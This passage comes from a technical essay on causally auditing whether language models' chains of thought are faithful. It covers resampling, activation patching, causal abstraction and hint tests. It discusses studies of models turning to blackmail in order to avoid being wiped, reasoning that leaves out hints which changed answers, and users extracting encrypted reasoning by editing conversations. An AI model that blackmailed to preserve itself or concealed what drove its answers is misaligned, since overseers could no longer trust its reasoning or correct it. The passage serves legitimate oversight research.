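importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003. If the outcome were yes or no and blackmail occurred in half of all runs, these scores would mean a change of two to four percentage points in that rate. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher.

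These averages are surprisingly low. Two batches of 100 runs from the same yes-or-no distribution differ by chance by a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average, unless nearly all the runs end the same way. Either the calculation smoothed or pooled the counts, or blackmail was already almost certain or almost ruled out where these sentences appeared. In the second case, hardly any sentence at those points could have had a large effect.

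The result also measures only the effect of the sentences, not the effect of the model's motives. Removing "My primary goal is survival" leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so the threat can still affect the decision without the model mentioning survival. An auditor would have to change the emails to test that. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and say that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation is at work inside the network. Elsewhere they suggest that the sentences are after-the-fact rationalisations, which goes further than the evidence that the sentences made little difference.

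### Selecting on later text

The stricter score conditions on every later sentence, so it can create a false effect, just as selecting transcripts by a confident sign-off can. Taken literally, the formula means sampling continuations and keeping only those that happen never to return to the topic.

Suppose that a planning sentence has no effect, and the model turns to blackmail in half of its runs with or without it. The model restates the plan in 90% of the runs with blackmail and 10% of the runs without. Of 100 runs without the original sentence, 5 blackmail runs and 45 other runs never restate the plan. An analyst who keeps only those 50 runs finds a blackmail rate of 10%, compared with 50% when the original sentence is in place, and wrongly concludes that the sentence had a large effect.

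The algorithm in the paper's appendix avoids much of this problem. When the content returns, the algorithm keeps the text up to that point and lets the model rewrite what follows, so a run that has turned to blackmail can stay in the sample instead of being discarded. If the algorithm always went back to the earliest similar sentence, it would perform a pure series of interventions, in which the model writes all the text itself with one topic ruled out at each sentence. In the example, the blackmail rate would then stay at 50%, provided restating the plan has no effect either.

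But the algorithm goes back to the closest match, which can leave a weaker match earlier in the text, and it stops after a fixed number of rounds. The score then uses only the runs that are free of the content throughout. So the procedure is mainly repeated intervention, followed by some conditioning on later text. The bias depends on how many runs this filter removes, which is probably more for plans, because they return more often. The filter also favours short runs, which have fewer chances to contain a match.

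The bias would exaggerate the effect of planning sentences, because a run that never again mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail. Their high score is therefore less reliable. The filter would presumably also raise the score for self-preservation sentences, by favouring runs in which the model accepts the shutdown. Their score was still near zero, which is fairly good evidence that they had little effect. In an experiment without such a filter, inserting self-preservation sentences into the reasoning also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

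### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or otherwise encouraged the model to reconsider. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model's reasoning in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled continuations at the point of insertion and picked those with the intended meaning.

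The off-policy sentences had effects clustered near zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail entirely. The researchers also checked whether the text immediately after each insertion took any notice of it. The table gives the share of insertions that the model passed over as if they weren't there:

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
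|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In the two decision scenarios, the model was least likely to ignore a resampled sentence. In the blackmail scenario, it ignored sentences it had written elsewhere no less often than other off-policy text, so a sentence has to fit what comes before it, not just sound like the model. For example, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" refers to the specific idea the model had just raised, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything.

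In mathematics, the pattern reversed, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Handwritten edits may therefore be less of a problem for the arithmetic experiments in the previous section than for audits of decisions.

The comparison may also be biased in favour of resampling. An auditor can only get a doubt by resampling at a point where the model is somewhat inclined to doubt, and the outcome may be easier to change there. Unless both kinds of insertion are made at exactly the same points, some of the difference could come from where the sentences were inserted rather than from the sentences themselves.

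### Whether models notice the edit

If a model can tell that someone has altered its reasoning, it may respond to the tampering instead of the content. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered a random half of the chains of thought given to GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all of which are open reasoning models. The models detected the changes no better than chance unless they were warned that their reasoning might have been altered, and even then they did only modestly better, often not significantly so. Many failed to notice even that the second half of the chain was missing. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

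The models found an irrelevant step much more often once the researchers told them that one had been inserted. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-OSS-120B found it 42.5% of the time and Qwen3 89.5%. But the step was a sentence about the Amazon rainforest, which is easy to notice in a calculation. The models found deleted or paraphrased steps only a few per cent of the time. In a related test, where they had to watch for edits while reasoning, their accuracy fell below chance when the inserted sentence was on topic but didn't follow from the text before it. A resampled step, which both fits the topic and follows from the text, should be even harder to notice.

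A model can react to an edit without mentioning it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' answers instead of their reasoning. As 19 open models with up to 72 billion parameters answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word such as "canoe". Asked for the capital of Australia, one model wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra", then corrected itself to Canberra. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, depending on the model, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. When they commented on the odd word, they tended to blame a typo, a joke of their own or the user's question.

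In all 19 models, surprisal rose after the substitutions, meaning the models gave lower probabilities to the words they went on to write. A misplaced "canoe" would make any text harder to continue, whoever put it there, so this rise doesn't show that the models detected interference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides more direct evidence of a mismatch between a model's plans and its text. In its experiments, a model's uncertainty rose when the text departed from the topic the model had internally settled on. Overwriting that stored topic to match the inserted text made the model less likely to report an insertion.

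Napa and colleagues expected closed frontier models to be the best at noticing edits, but couldn't test them because the companies' interfaces don't let outside developers write part of the model's reasoning. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, approximated this by starting the model's visible reply with text labelled as thinking and letting the model continue. The text argued against a harmless preference that the model expressed consistently, such as liking indie games more than blockbusters. They acknowledge that this differs from editing hidden reasoning.

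When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, whether it had written the text itself, its balanced accuracy was 67.6% (guessing would score 50%). It never denied writing its own text, so this score means it recognised about 35% of the edits. More detailed prompting raised that to as much as 95%. In a separate test with altered conversations, models that were only told to continue almost never mentioned the alteration.

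Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of the cases where the inserted thinking argued against that preference. In about half of those cases, it did so without identifying the text as foreign when asked. An auditor who saw only the final answer might conclude that the model ignores its reasoning, when it may be reverting to a strong preference.

Wang and colleagues found that when another model rephrased the inserted thinking, Claude models became much more likely to recognise it as foreign, but not consistently more likely to revert. They reverted mainly when the text opposed their usual preference. Matching the model's style can therefore make an edit harder to detect without making the model more likely to go along with it.

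## Intervening on activations inside the network

An auditor can also keep the text fixed and change the activations. This is necessary for testing explanations about the network rather than the transcript, such as "The model had settled on B before it wrote any reasoning."

Researchers usually support a claim like that with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's activations. Probing is a form of conditioning, so it can show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it.

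Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. They match three experiments to the levels of Pearl's hierarchy and list what each one supports:

| Level | Experiment | Supports | Doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Predict refusal from the activations at one layer | Refusal can be decoded from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
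| Intervention | Replace those activations and measure refusals | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | Take one harmful request the model complied with, and find a change that would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | The change would work on other requests |

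An accurate probe can mislead because of confounding. For example, an earlier layer may detect that a request mentions weapons, and this may affect both the activations the probe reads and, by another route, whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe was accurate but pushing the activations in the direction it had found did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

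They find the same mismatch in automated labelling. In this method, a language model describes what seems to activate a feature (a pattern in the activations), and researchers check whether the description predicts the feature's activity on new text. A good prediction is only an association, so it doesn't show that the network uses the feature as the label suggests. Such labels can score well even on random structure.

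Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when the claim is about a specific change to the activations in a specific run, since the auditor can make the change and rerun the prompt with the same sampling noise. Their view is more convincing for claims about concepts, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would amount to the model recognising that a request is harmful.

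### Clean, source and patched runs

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions, which is how a step affects the text after it.

Activation patching replaces some of these numbers with numbers from another run. It takes three runs:

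1. In the clean run, the model processes the original text, and the auditor records the answer.
2. In the source run, the model processes a text that differs in the respect under test. The auditor saves the activations at a chosen layer and position.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the original text again, but the auditor overwrites the activations at that layer and position with the saved ones. Everything after that runs as usual.

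For the pens question, the source text could have "four packs cost £6" as step 3. The auditor would save the activations at the "6" and write them over the activations at the "8" in the original. If x is the original text, x′ the source text and h the chosen activations, the patched run gives

P(Y | x, do(h = h(x′)))

This cuts the arrows into h and leaves every other route from the text to the answer open. If the answer changes from B to A, the activations at that point carried information about the total, and the model used that information. If the model still answers B, it may not use step 3, or it may get the total from another layer or position.

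Replacing h with zeros or random noise is also an intervention, but those values rarely occur in normal use, and a changed answer might only mean that the network had broken down. Saved activations come from a real run, although the network has never had them in this exact context. As a control, researchers usually also patch the same activations into an irrelevant position.

### Patches with a predicted answer

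In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) designed patches that should each produce a particular answer, as the edited checklists did in the earlier work on text. Their tasks are chains of lookups among made-up names, so the model can't know the answers from training. A prompt might say that the guard of Zorvik is Plenta and the mentor of Plenta is Grunkum, and ask for the mentor of the guard of Zorvik. The model writes "Step 1: Plenta", "Step 2: Grunkum" and then the answer.

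In the source run for step 1, the prompt lists Tavro instead of Plenta as the guard of Zorvik, so the model writes "Step 1: Tavro". The researchers save the activations at "Tavro" and patch them in at "Plenta" in the original run, then let the model continue. The original prompt also lists Dossil as the mentor of Tavro, so if the model uses the content of step 1, it should now answer Dossil. Any other new answer counts as a disruption rather than a success.

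The researchers wrote 250 problems with two to six lookups each and tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B. They kept only the problems that a model solved in the required format, which left 224 for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with patches at layer 8 of 36 unless the table says otherwise:

| Intervention | Runs that gave the predicted answer |
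|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch the written step at layer 4 | 78.3% |
| Patch the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the written step as text | 88.2% |

Patches made after the model had given its answer never changed it, as expected. Patches to the step stopped working by layer 20. The researchers suggest that the text after a step draws on it in the early and middle layers, so patching the step in a later layer has no effect.

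The smaller model gave the predicted answer 54.8% of the time at its best middle layer. Its rate fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on problems with six, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79% throughout. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the smaller model's written steps become less important to its answers as problems get longer. But they tested it only on the problems it had solved, fewer than half of the total. The long problems that a weak model solves may be unusual, for instance because the model found the answer without relying on its steps.

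The researchers treat the 83% from patching the prompt as an upper limit and say that the written steps achieve about 96% of it, but the layer-8 figures give 93%. Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, so 83% isn't really an upper limit on the effect of changing a step.

### Does editing text overstate faithfulness?

On matched cases, the text edit succeeded 11.4 percentage points more often than the patch. Only the text edit produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their written steps, and that its results should be treated as upper bounds.

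The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two interventions change different things. Editing "Plenta" to "Tavro" changes the input at that position, so every layer there computes something new. A patch at layer 8 changes only that layer's output and what later layers compute from it. When the model generates the next step, its first eight layers can still attend to the activations for Plenta, while the later layers attend to those for Tavro. The patched run therefore gives the model mixed information about step 1, so we would expect a lower success rate even if the model relies on that step completely.

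Replacing the numbers that represent the input token, before any layer has processed them, is the same computation as replacing the token itself. Text editing is therefore the limiting case of patching, provided the two names have the same number of tokens. When they didn't, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane had to cut the patch short, which may have caused a few more patches to fail.

One objection to text edits is that the model may simply be rereading a transcript that is now inconsistent. Rereading is the effect an auditor wants to measure, since the model can only use a written step in later text by reading it back. The inconsistency is a more serious concern, because the edited step contradicts the prompt, but it would normally make the model less likely to follow the edit and so reduce the measured effect.

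Unlike the text edit, the patch also uses activations saved from a run in which the prompt named Tavro as Zorvik's guard. By layer 8, these activations may reflect that fact as well as the name, which could explain some of the 14 cases where only the patch worked. The researchers acknowledge that early patches overlap with replacing the token and that text edits are visible in the context, but they still treat the patch as the true measure.

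Their results by length suggest another explanation for the gap, which was 20.2 points on problems with two lookups and 6.6 on problems with six. The tests cover every step, including the last, where the model only has to copy a name onto the answer line. Copying may depend heavily on the lowest layers, where the name is easiest to read. If the whole gap came from last steps, at about 40 points each, it would be 20 points on two-lookup problems, where half of the steps are last steps, and 6.7 on six-lookup problems, where a sixth are. Other patterns could produce the same two figures, but separate results for last steps would show whether this explanation is right.

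A more direct test would be to save the activations at every layer from the text-edited run and patch them all in at once, which should reproduce the text edit exactly. The researchers could then leave out the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on. The success rate would fall as they left out layers that the later text depended on. Until someone does this, 76.9% is best read as how often the content of a step affects later text through layer 8 and above, and 88.2% as how often it affects later text at all.

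### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) patched whole chains of thought in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*. They call their measure CoT-mediated influence in that paper and the CoT Mediation Index in *Bypassing the Rationale*, and shorten both names to CMI.

They start with a prompt that contains reasoning and overwrite the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a prompt that has none. Let Δ_cot be the resulting drop in the log-probability of a fixed answer. They then patch the same number of random tokens outside the reasoning and call that drop Δ_ctrl. If the answer becomes more likely, the drop counts as zero. The index is

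CMI = max(0, Δ_cot − Δ_ctrl) / (Δ_cot + Δ_ctrl)

If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 3 and patching random tokens lowers it by 1, the index is 2/4 = 0.5. Subtracting the control is sensible because some networks are fragile and any patch will damage them. But if both patches lower the log-probability by 3, the index is zero, even though patching the reasoning made the answer about 20 times less likely. An index of zero therefore doesn't show that the answer is independent of the reasoning. An index of one is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it only requires that the control patch did no damage.

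The main results come from eight prompts and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Averaged over layers, they were:

| Type of question | CMI of each prompt |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.08, 0, 0.13 |
| Logic | 0.37, 0.56, 0 |
| Factual | 0, 0 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass their reasoning and produce the answer through a separate pathway. Eight prompts are too few to generalise much from, and the researchers wrote the reasoning themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how the model uses reasoning it generates itself. The highest score came from an argument that Bob must be the oldest because he is between Alice and Carol in age. The paper's summary of the results gives the highest score as 0.375, but its detailed figures give 0.564.

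The prompts are a bigger problem. As printed, both versions of each prompt end with the answer, for example "Final answer: France". If the researchers used them in this form, they measured how likely the model was to write "France" a second time. This would explain why the model gave "France" a log-probability of −12.3, or about 1 in 220,000, straight after a passage saying that Paris is the capital of France. The reasoning could easily have no effect on whether the model repeats the answer.

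Averaging over layers also makes the index hard to interpret. One arithmetic prompt averaged 0.08 but reached 1.0 at its most responsive layers. In the lookup experiment, patches worked well at layer 8 and not at all from layer 20 onward, so an average over all 36 layers would have greatly understated the model's reliance on its steps. Reporting the index at every layer is more useful. On StrategyQA, the influence of the reasoning peaked in the last few of Qwen's 24 layers but in the first three layers of DialoGPT-large, an older Microsoft model. *Bypassing the Rationale* extends the method to more models and reports that the influence is usually confined to a narrow band of layers. It also finds stronger mediation in models tuned for reasoning than in larger models without that tuning.

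Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, patched in the opposite direction, from runs with chain-of-thought prompts into runs without them. They first broke the activations into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active components. Swapping in features from the chain-of-thought runs made correct answers to GSM8K problems significantly more likely in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter version.

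They present this as evidence about whether reasoning is faithful. However, their chain-of-thought prompt was three worked examples followed by the question, and they took the activations from its last token, before the model had written anything. The experiment therefore shows that worked examples put useful information into the network, but it doesn't test whether the model's own reasoning steps affect its answer.

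### Reasoning that is never written as text

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without producing words. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds its final layer's activations back in as the next input at each reasoning step, instead of choosing a token. Another method, CODI, trains a model to reason this way by matching some of its activations to those of a model that writes its reasoning out. These reasoning steps contain no text to edit, so an auditor has to intervene on the activations.

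In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three small models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B. Each model took six latent steps before answering. The researchers' structural causal model has the same form as Khanzadeh's, with latent states h₁ to h₆ in place of the written steps.

The intervention do(hₜ = 0) sets every number in one latent state to zero, and the model then computes the remaining states and the answer. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. The middle steps often mattered more than the others, and the stronger models were less sensitive overall.

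Setting a latent state to zero is the latent equivalent of an off-policy edit. The model would never produce such a state itself, and researchers can't predict which answer should follow, so a changed answer may only mean that the edit disrupted the model. An unchanged answer is ambiguous too, because another latent state may hold the same information. Swapping in the latent state from a similar problem with different numbers would avoid using a state the model never produces, and researchers could work out the expected answer in advance.

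Li and colleagues also stopped the model after each step and made it answer. On CommonsenseQA, the share of questions solved rose quickly and then levelled off, whereas on GSM8K it often kept rising up to the sixth step. But they counted a question as solved once the model had answered it correctly, even if it later got it wrong, so the share could never fall and lucky guesses raised it. A model that guessed independently among five options at each step would be counted as solving 74% of the questions by the sixth step.

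To see how the steps affect one another, researchers zeroed one state and measured how much the model's answer would change at each later step. In ordinary written reasoning, this mostly affected the next step. In latent reasoning, early steps often affected the final step directly. The two results aren't quite comparable, because a latent state passes whole into the next step, while the final-layer activations in written reasoning can affect later text only through the token the model outputs.

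A last experiment compared two ways of reading a latent state, using yes-or-no questions that the model answered differently on different runs. When the researchers scored the two answers in the usual format, the model strongly favoured one of them from the first steps. When they placed the latent state in a separate, handwritten context and read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", both stayed substantial until the last step. The two readings would therefore lead an auditor to different conclusions about when the model settled on an answer. Neither reading changes the latent state, so neither can establish which of the two signals the final answer depends on.

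### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching one place tests one claim, but an explanation can also describe a complete procedure. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a criterion for when a simple algorithm accurately summarises everything that a network's weights and activations do. The algorithm and the network should respond in the same way to matching interventions.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm adds the first two and then adds the third. Its one intermediate variable, S, is the sum of the first two numbers. The auditor proposes that a group of activations holds S, and tests this with an interchange intervention, a patch applied to the network and the algorithm together.

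Take 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 as the base problem and 6 + 1 + 7 = 14 as the source. In the algorithm, S is 7 in the source problem. Setting S to 7 in the base problem gives 7 + 4 = 11. In the network, the auditor copies the proposed activations from the source run into the base run. The output depends on what those activations really hold:

| Content of the copied activations | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |
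| The first number | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The sum of the first two numbers | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| The final total | 14 |

An output of 11 supports the proposal. Ordinary test questions can't provide this evidence, because a network that adds the last two numbers first gives the same answers to all of them.

One agreement could be luck, so the auditor repeats the swap with many pairs of problems. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If they agree on 940 swaps out of 1,000, the accuracy is 0.94. When the source and the base are the same problem, the swap changes nothing, and the measure is just ordinary accuracy. Perfect agreement is rare in large networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers usually aim for an approximate abstraction.

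Geiger and colleagues give an example in which a small network and the proposed algorithm agree on every swap. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the network, which they built by hand, four neurons hold the result for the first pair and four others hold the result for the second. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps for each intermediate result and more than half a million for both together.

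Trained networks rarely represent a variable in a single, separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the auditor convert the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert back. Distributed alignment search learns the conversion by adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The standard version allows only rotations, a type of linear map.

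### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

A translation trained to produce agreement might succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can happen. If the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves the same task. The most important conditions are that each layer's activations still determine the whole input, and that some setting of each layer's activations would produce each possible output.

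The addition example helps show why. Because the activations determine the input, an unrestricted translation can in effect recover all three numbers from the base run and the source run, do the addition itself to get the algorithm's answer, 11, and produce activations that make the network output 11. It would do the same for an algorithm that adds the last two numbers first, so the auditor could not learn from agreement which algorithm the network uses.

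Sutter and colleagues showed that such translations can also be learned in practice. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. With a flexible translation, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. It also fitted two small trained models that couldn't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

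However, the translations had low accuracy when the researchers trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training examples. Auditors can use the same test, because a translation that captured a real variable for word order should also work for new names.

The other obvious remedy is to restrict the translation to linear maps. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, agreement under linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while flexible maps fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. They find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and a more flexible map may appear to find a variable even if the network doesn't store it.

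It is unclear how often that matters for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with clearly non-linear representations, but no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable that way. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, although researchers will mostly find linear representations if they mostly use linear maps to search.

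Linear maps can mislead as well. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes maps that link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the auditor proposed. In one of its tasks, the grammatical gender of a subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Plain rotations were less prone to this than a more flexible kind of linear map, but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed the flexibility. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm doesn't by itself reveal where the network represents each variable.

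An auditor who reports high agreement should say what kind of translation produced it and how well that translation worked on new inputs. It also helps to repeat the whole procedure on the same network with random weights, and again with a rival algorithm, such as one that adds the last two numbers first. If either fits equally well, the agreement is not evidence for the proposed algorithm.

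## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be edited

An auditor needs write access to a model's reasoning to edit a step, and access to the network itself to patch an activation. As of late 2026, the companies behind the main closed models give outsiders neither kind of access to their current reasoning models. Outside auditors can still change the input and read the output, but this supports fewer causal claims.

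### What the providers allow

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Developers get either a summary written by a different model or no reasoning text. They receive the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that they can send it back unchanged with the next message. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and Anthropic's *extended thinking* told developers who needed full reasoning from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team.

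Anthropic also no longer allows prefilling in Claude models from version 4.6 onward. Prefilling lets a developer write the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Wang and colleagues used it to test Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either. It provides summaries on request and encrypts the reasoning that developers pass from one call to the next. xAI's *Reasoning* describes much the same arrangement for Grok 4.7, as does Google's *Gemini thinking* for Gemini models up to 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Thinking* mentions a "full thinking process" in its introduction, but its later instructions describe only summaries.

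One reason for the secrecy is distillation, training another model on a company's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, such an edit now causes an error unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning that came after the edited text. The same applies to some slightly older models if the developer's account was created on or after August 31, 2026. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes the reasoning after such an edit.

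This can spoil an audit of an agent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an email in an agent's inbox influenced a later decision, and rewrites the email in a saved conversation. If the provider then drops the agent's earlier reasoning, the edited run differs from the original in two ways, and either could explain a different decision. The auditor should instead rerun the agent from the changed email onward, or leave the earlier reasoning out of both runs.

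These restrictions rule out truncating the reasoning, inserting mistakes, resampling a single step, and moving reasoning produced with a hint to a prompt without the hint. An auditor could paste edited reasoning into the user's message, but that would test something different, because the model would still do its own hidden reasoning before answering.

Auditors also can't change the temperature of recent Claude models, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. This means they can't make the model always pick the most probable token, so comparing one run with an edit to one run without it isn't enough.

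Open models don't have these limits. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* covers how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, which its hosted models don't offer. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the company's own service returns the chain of thought. Spring's *Class DeepSeekAssistantMessage*, from a third-party library, describes a flag that marks supplied text as the start of the model's reply, which is a form of prefilling.

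### Inserting a hint

The auditor can still ask the same question with and without a hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2023. Somov and colleagues describe the method as hiding cues in the input and checking whether the model mentions them in its reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025).

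The first part of the test compares the model's answers with and without the hint. In the earlier invented example, the model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% of runs without it. With 100 runs of each, the estimated effect is 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.28 to 0.52. Because the auditor decides which runs contain the hint, no confounder can explain the difference.

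The second part of the test is to check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose that it does in 15 of the 60 runs that gave the hinted answer. By the earlier calculation, at least 40 of the 60 would have given a different answer without the hint. Even if all 15 mentions are among those 40, the hint changed the answer in at least 25 runs whose reasoning never mentions it. The reasoning in those runs does not fully explain the answer.

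A hint can affect a model's answer by influencing its reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint, as Macar and colleagues found. A mention doesn't prove that the hint mattered either, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

For a closed model, the auditor has to look for the hint in a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may leave out a passing reference to a hint. A summary that mentions the hint is therefore better evidence about the raw reasoning than a summary that doesn't. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the reply is unlikely to help, because several recent Claude models may refuse, and a model that complied would be writing new text that could differ from the original.

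### Substituting a premise

*Interventional Grounding Audits* (2026) tests whether individual reasoning steps depend on individual premises. It uses ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems whose known proofs show which premises each step should depend on.

A problem in this style might say that every brimpus is a yumpus, that every yumpus is opaque, and that Rex is a brimpus. The model writes "Rex is a yumpus" and then "Rex is opaque". The auditor changes the first premise to "every brimpus is a zorpus", where "zorpus" is a new word, and runs the model again. If the first step depends on that premise, the model should now write "Rex is a zorpus". The second step no longer follows, because the problem doesn't say whether a zorpus is opaque. If the model still writes "Rex is opaque", it didn't infer that from the first step and the premises.

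The researchers applied this method to 50 problems with GPT-4o and scored it with F1, which balances missed dependencies against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.783, compared with 0.346 for a baseline using self-consistency, or agreement among repeated runs. On just the dependencies that determine which property a step assigns, it scored 0.835. Its recall, the share of true dependencies it found, was 97.4%.

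With recall that high, the F1 scores imply that between 27% and 35% of the dependencies the method reported were absent from the proof, depending on which F1 score the recall belongs to. Some of these dependencies may be real, because a proof describes how to solve the problem correctly, and GPT-4o may have used a premise it didn't need. Others may be sampling noise, which reruns of the unedited problem would measure.

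The audit also found that 28% of the correctly solved problems contained at least one step that didn't respond to premises it should have depended on. The paper calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning", but it may largely be the 97.4% recall result described another way. If each problem had about twelve dependencies and the method missed 2.6% of them at random, about 27% of problems would have at least one miss. The paper treats a missing response as the method's error when it calculates recall and as the model's error when it reports the 28%, and the proofs alone can't show which it is.

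GPT-4o wrote its steps in the visible reply, so the researchers could compare them one by one. A closed reasoning model would return only a summary of its hidden steps, but an auditor could still check whether substituting a premise changes the final answer.

### What changing the input leaves open

Adding a hint and substituting a premise are interventions on the input, Q. They identify the input's effect on the answer, P(y | do(q)), and, if the reasoning is visible, on the reasoning, P(r | do(q)). Neither intervention sets the reasoning, so neither identifies the effect of the reasoning on the answer.

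In the hint example, the auditor sees a rate of 20% without the hint and 60% with it. If the hint works entirely through the reasoning, pasting the hinted reasoning into a hint-free prompt would give 60%, and pasting the unhinted reasoning into a hinted prompt would give 20%. If the hint bypasses the reasoning, the first test would give 20% and the second 60%. An auditor who can't paste reasoning can't distinguish the two cases, because the original rates are the same in both.

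Some models allow a cruder intervention in which developers turn the reasoning off. This is possible with Claude Sonnet 5, but not with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Grok 4.7. Comparing answers with and without reasoning estimates the effect of reasoning as a whole, but not of any particular step. The comparison is still imperfect. Anthropic writes the thinking setting into the prompt, so switching it also changes the prompt. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may still write reasoning-style text in its reply with thinking off.

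An auditor can also remove hidden reasoning between turns. On GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol, developers choose whether the model has access to its reasoning from earlier turns. Suppose a model answers B to the pens question, and the auditor then asks why. The auditor can run this second turn with and without the hidden reasoning, keeping the visible conversation the same, to test whether the explanation draws on that reasoning. This doesn't test whether the answer drew on it, because the model gave its answer before the auditor removed the reasoning.

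### The rules of the do-calculus

Sometimes an auditor can't run the model and has only a log. The do-calculus has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do( ), with the aim of leaving only ordinary probabilities.

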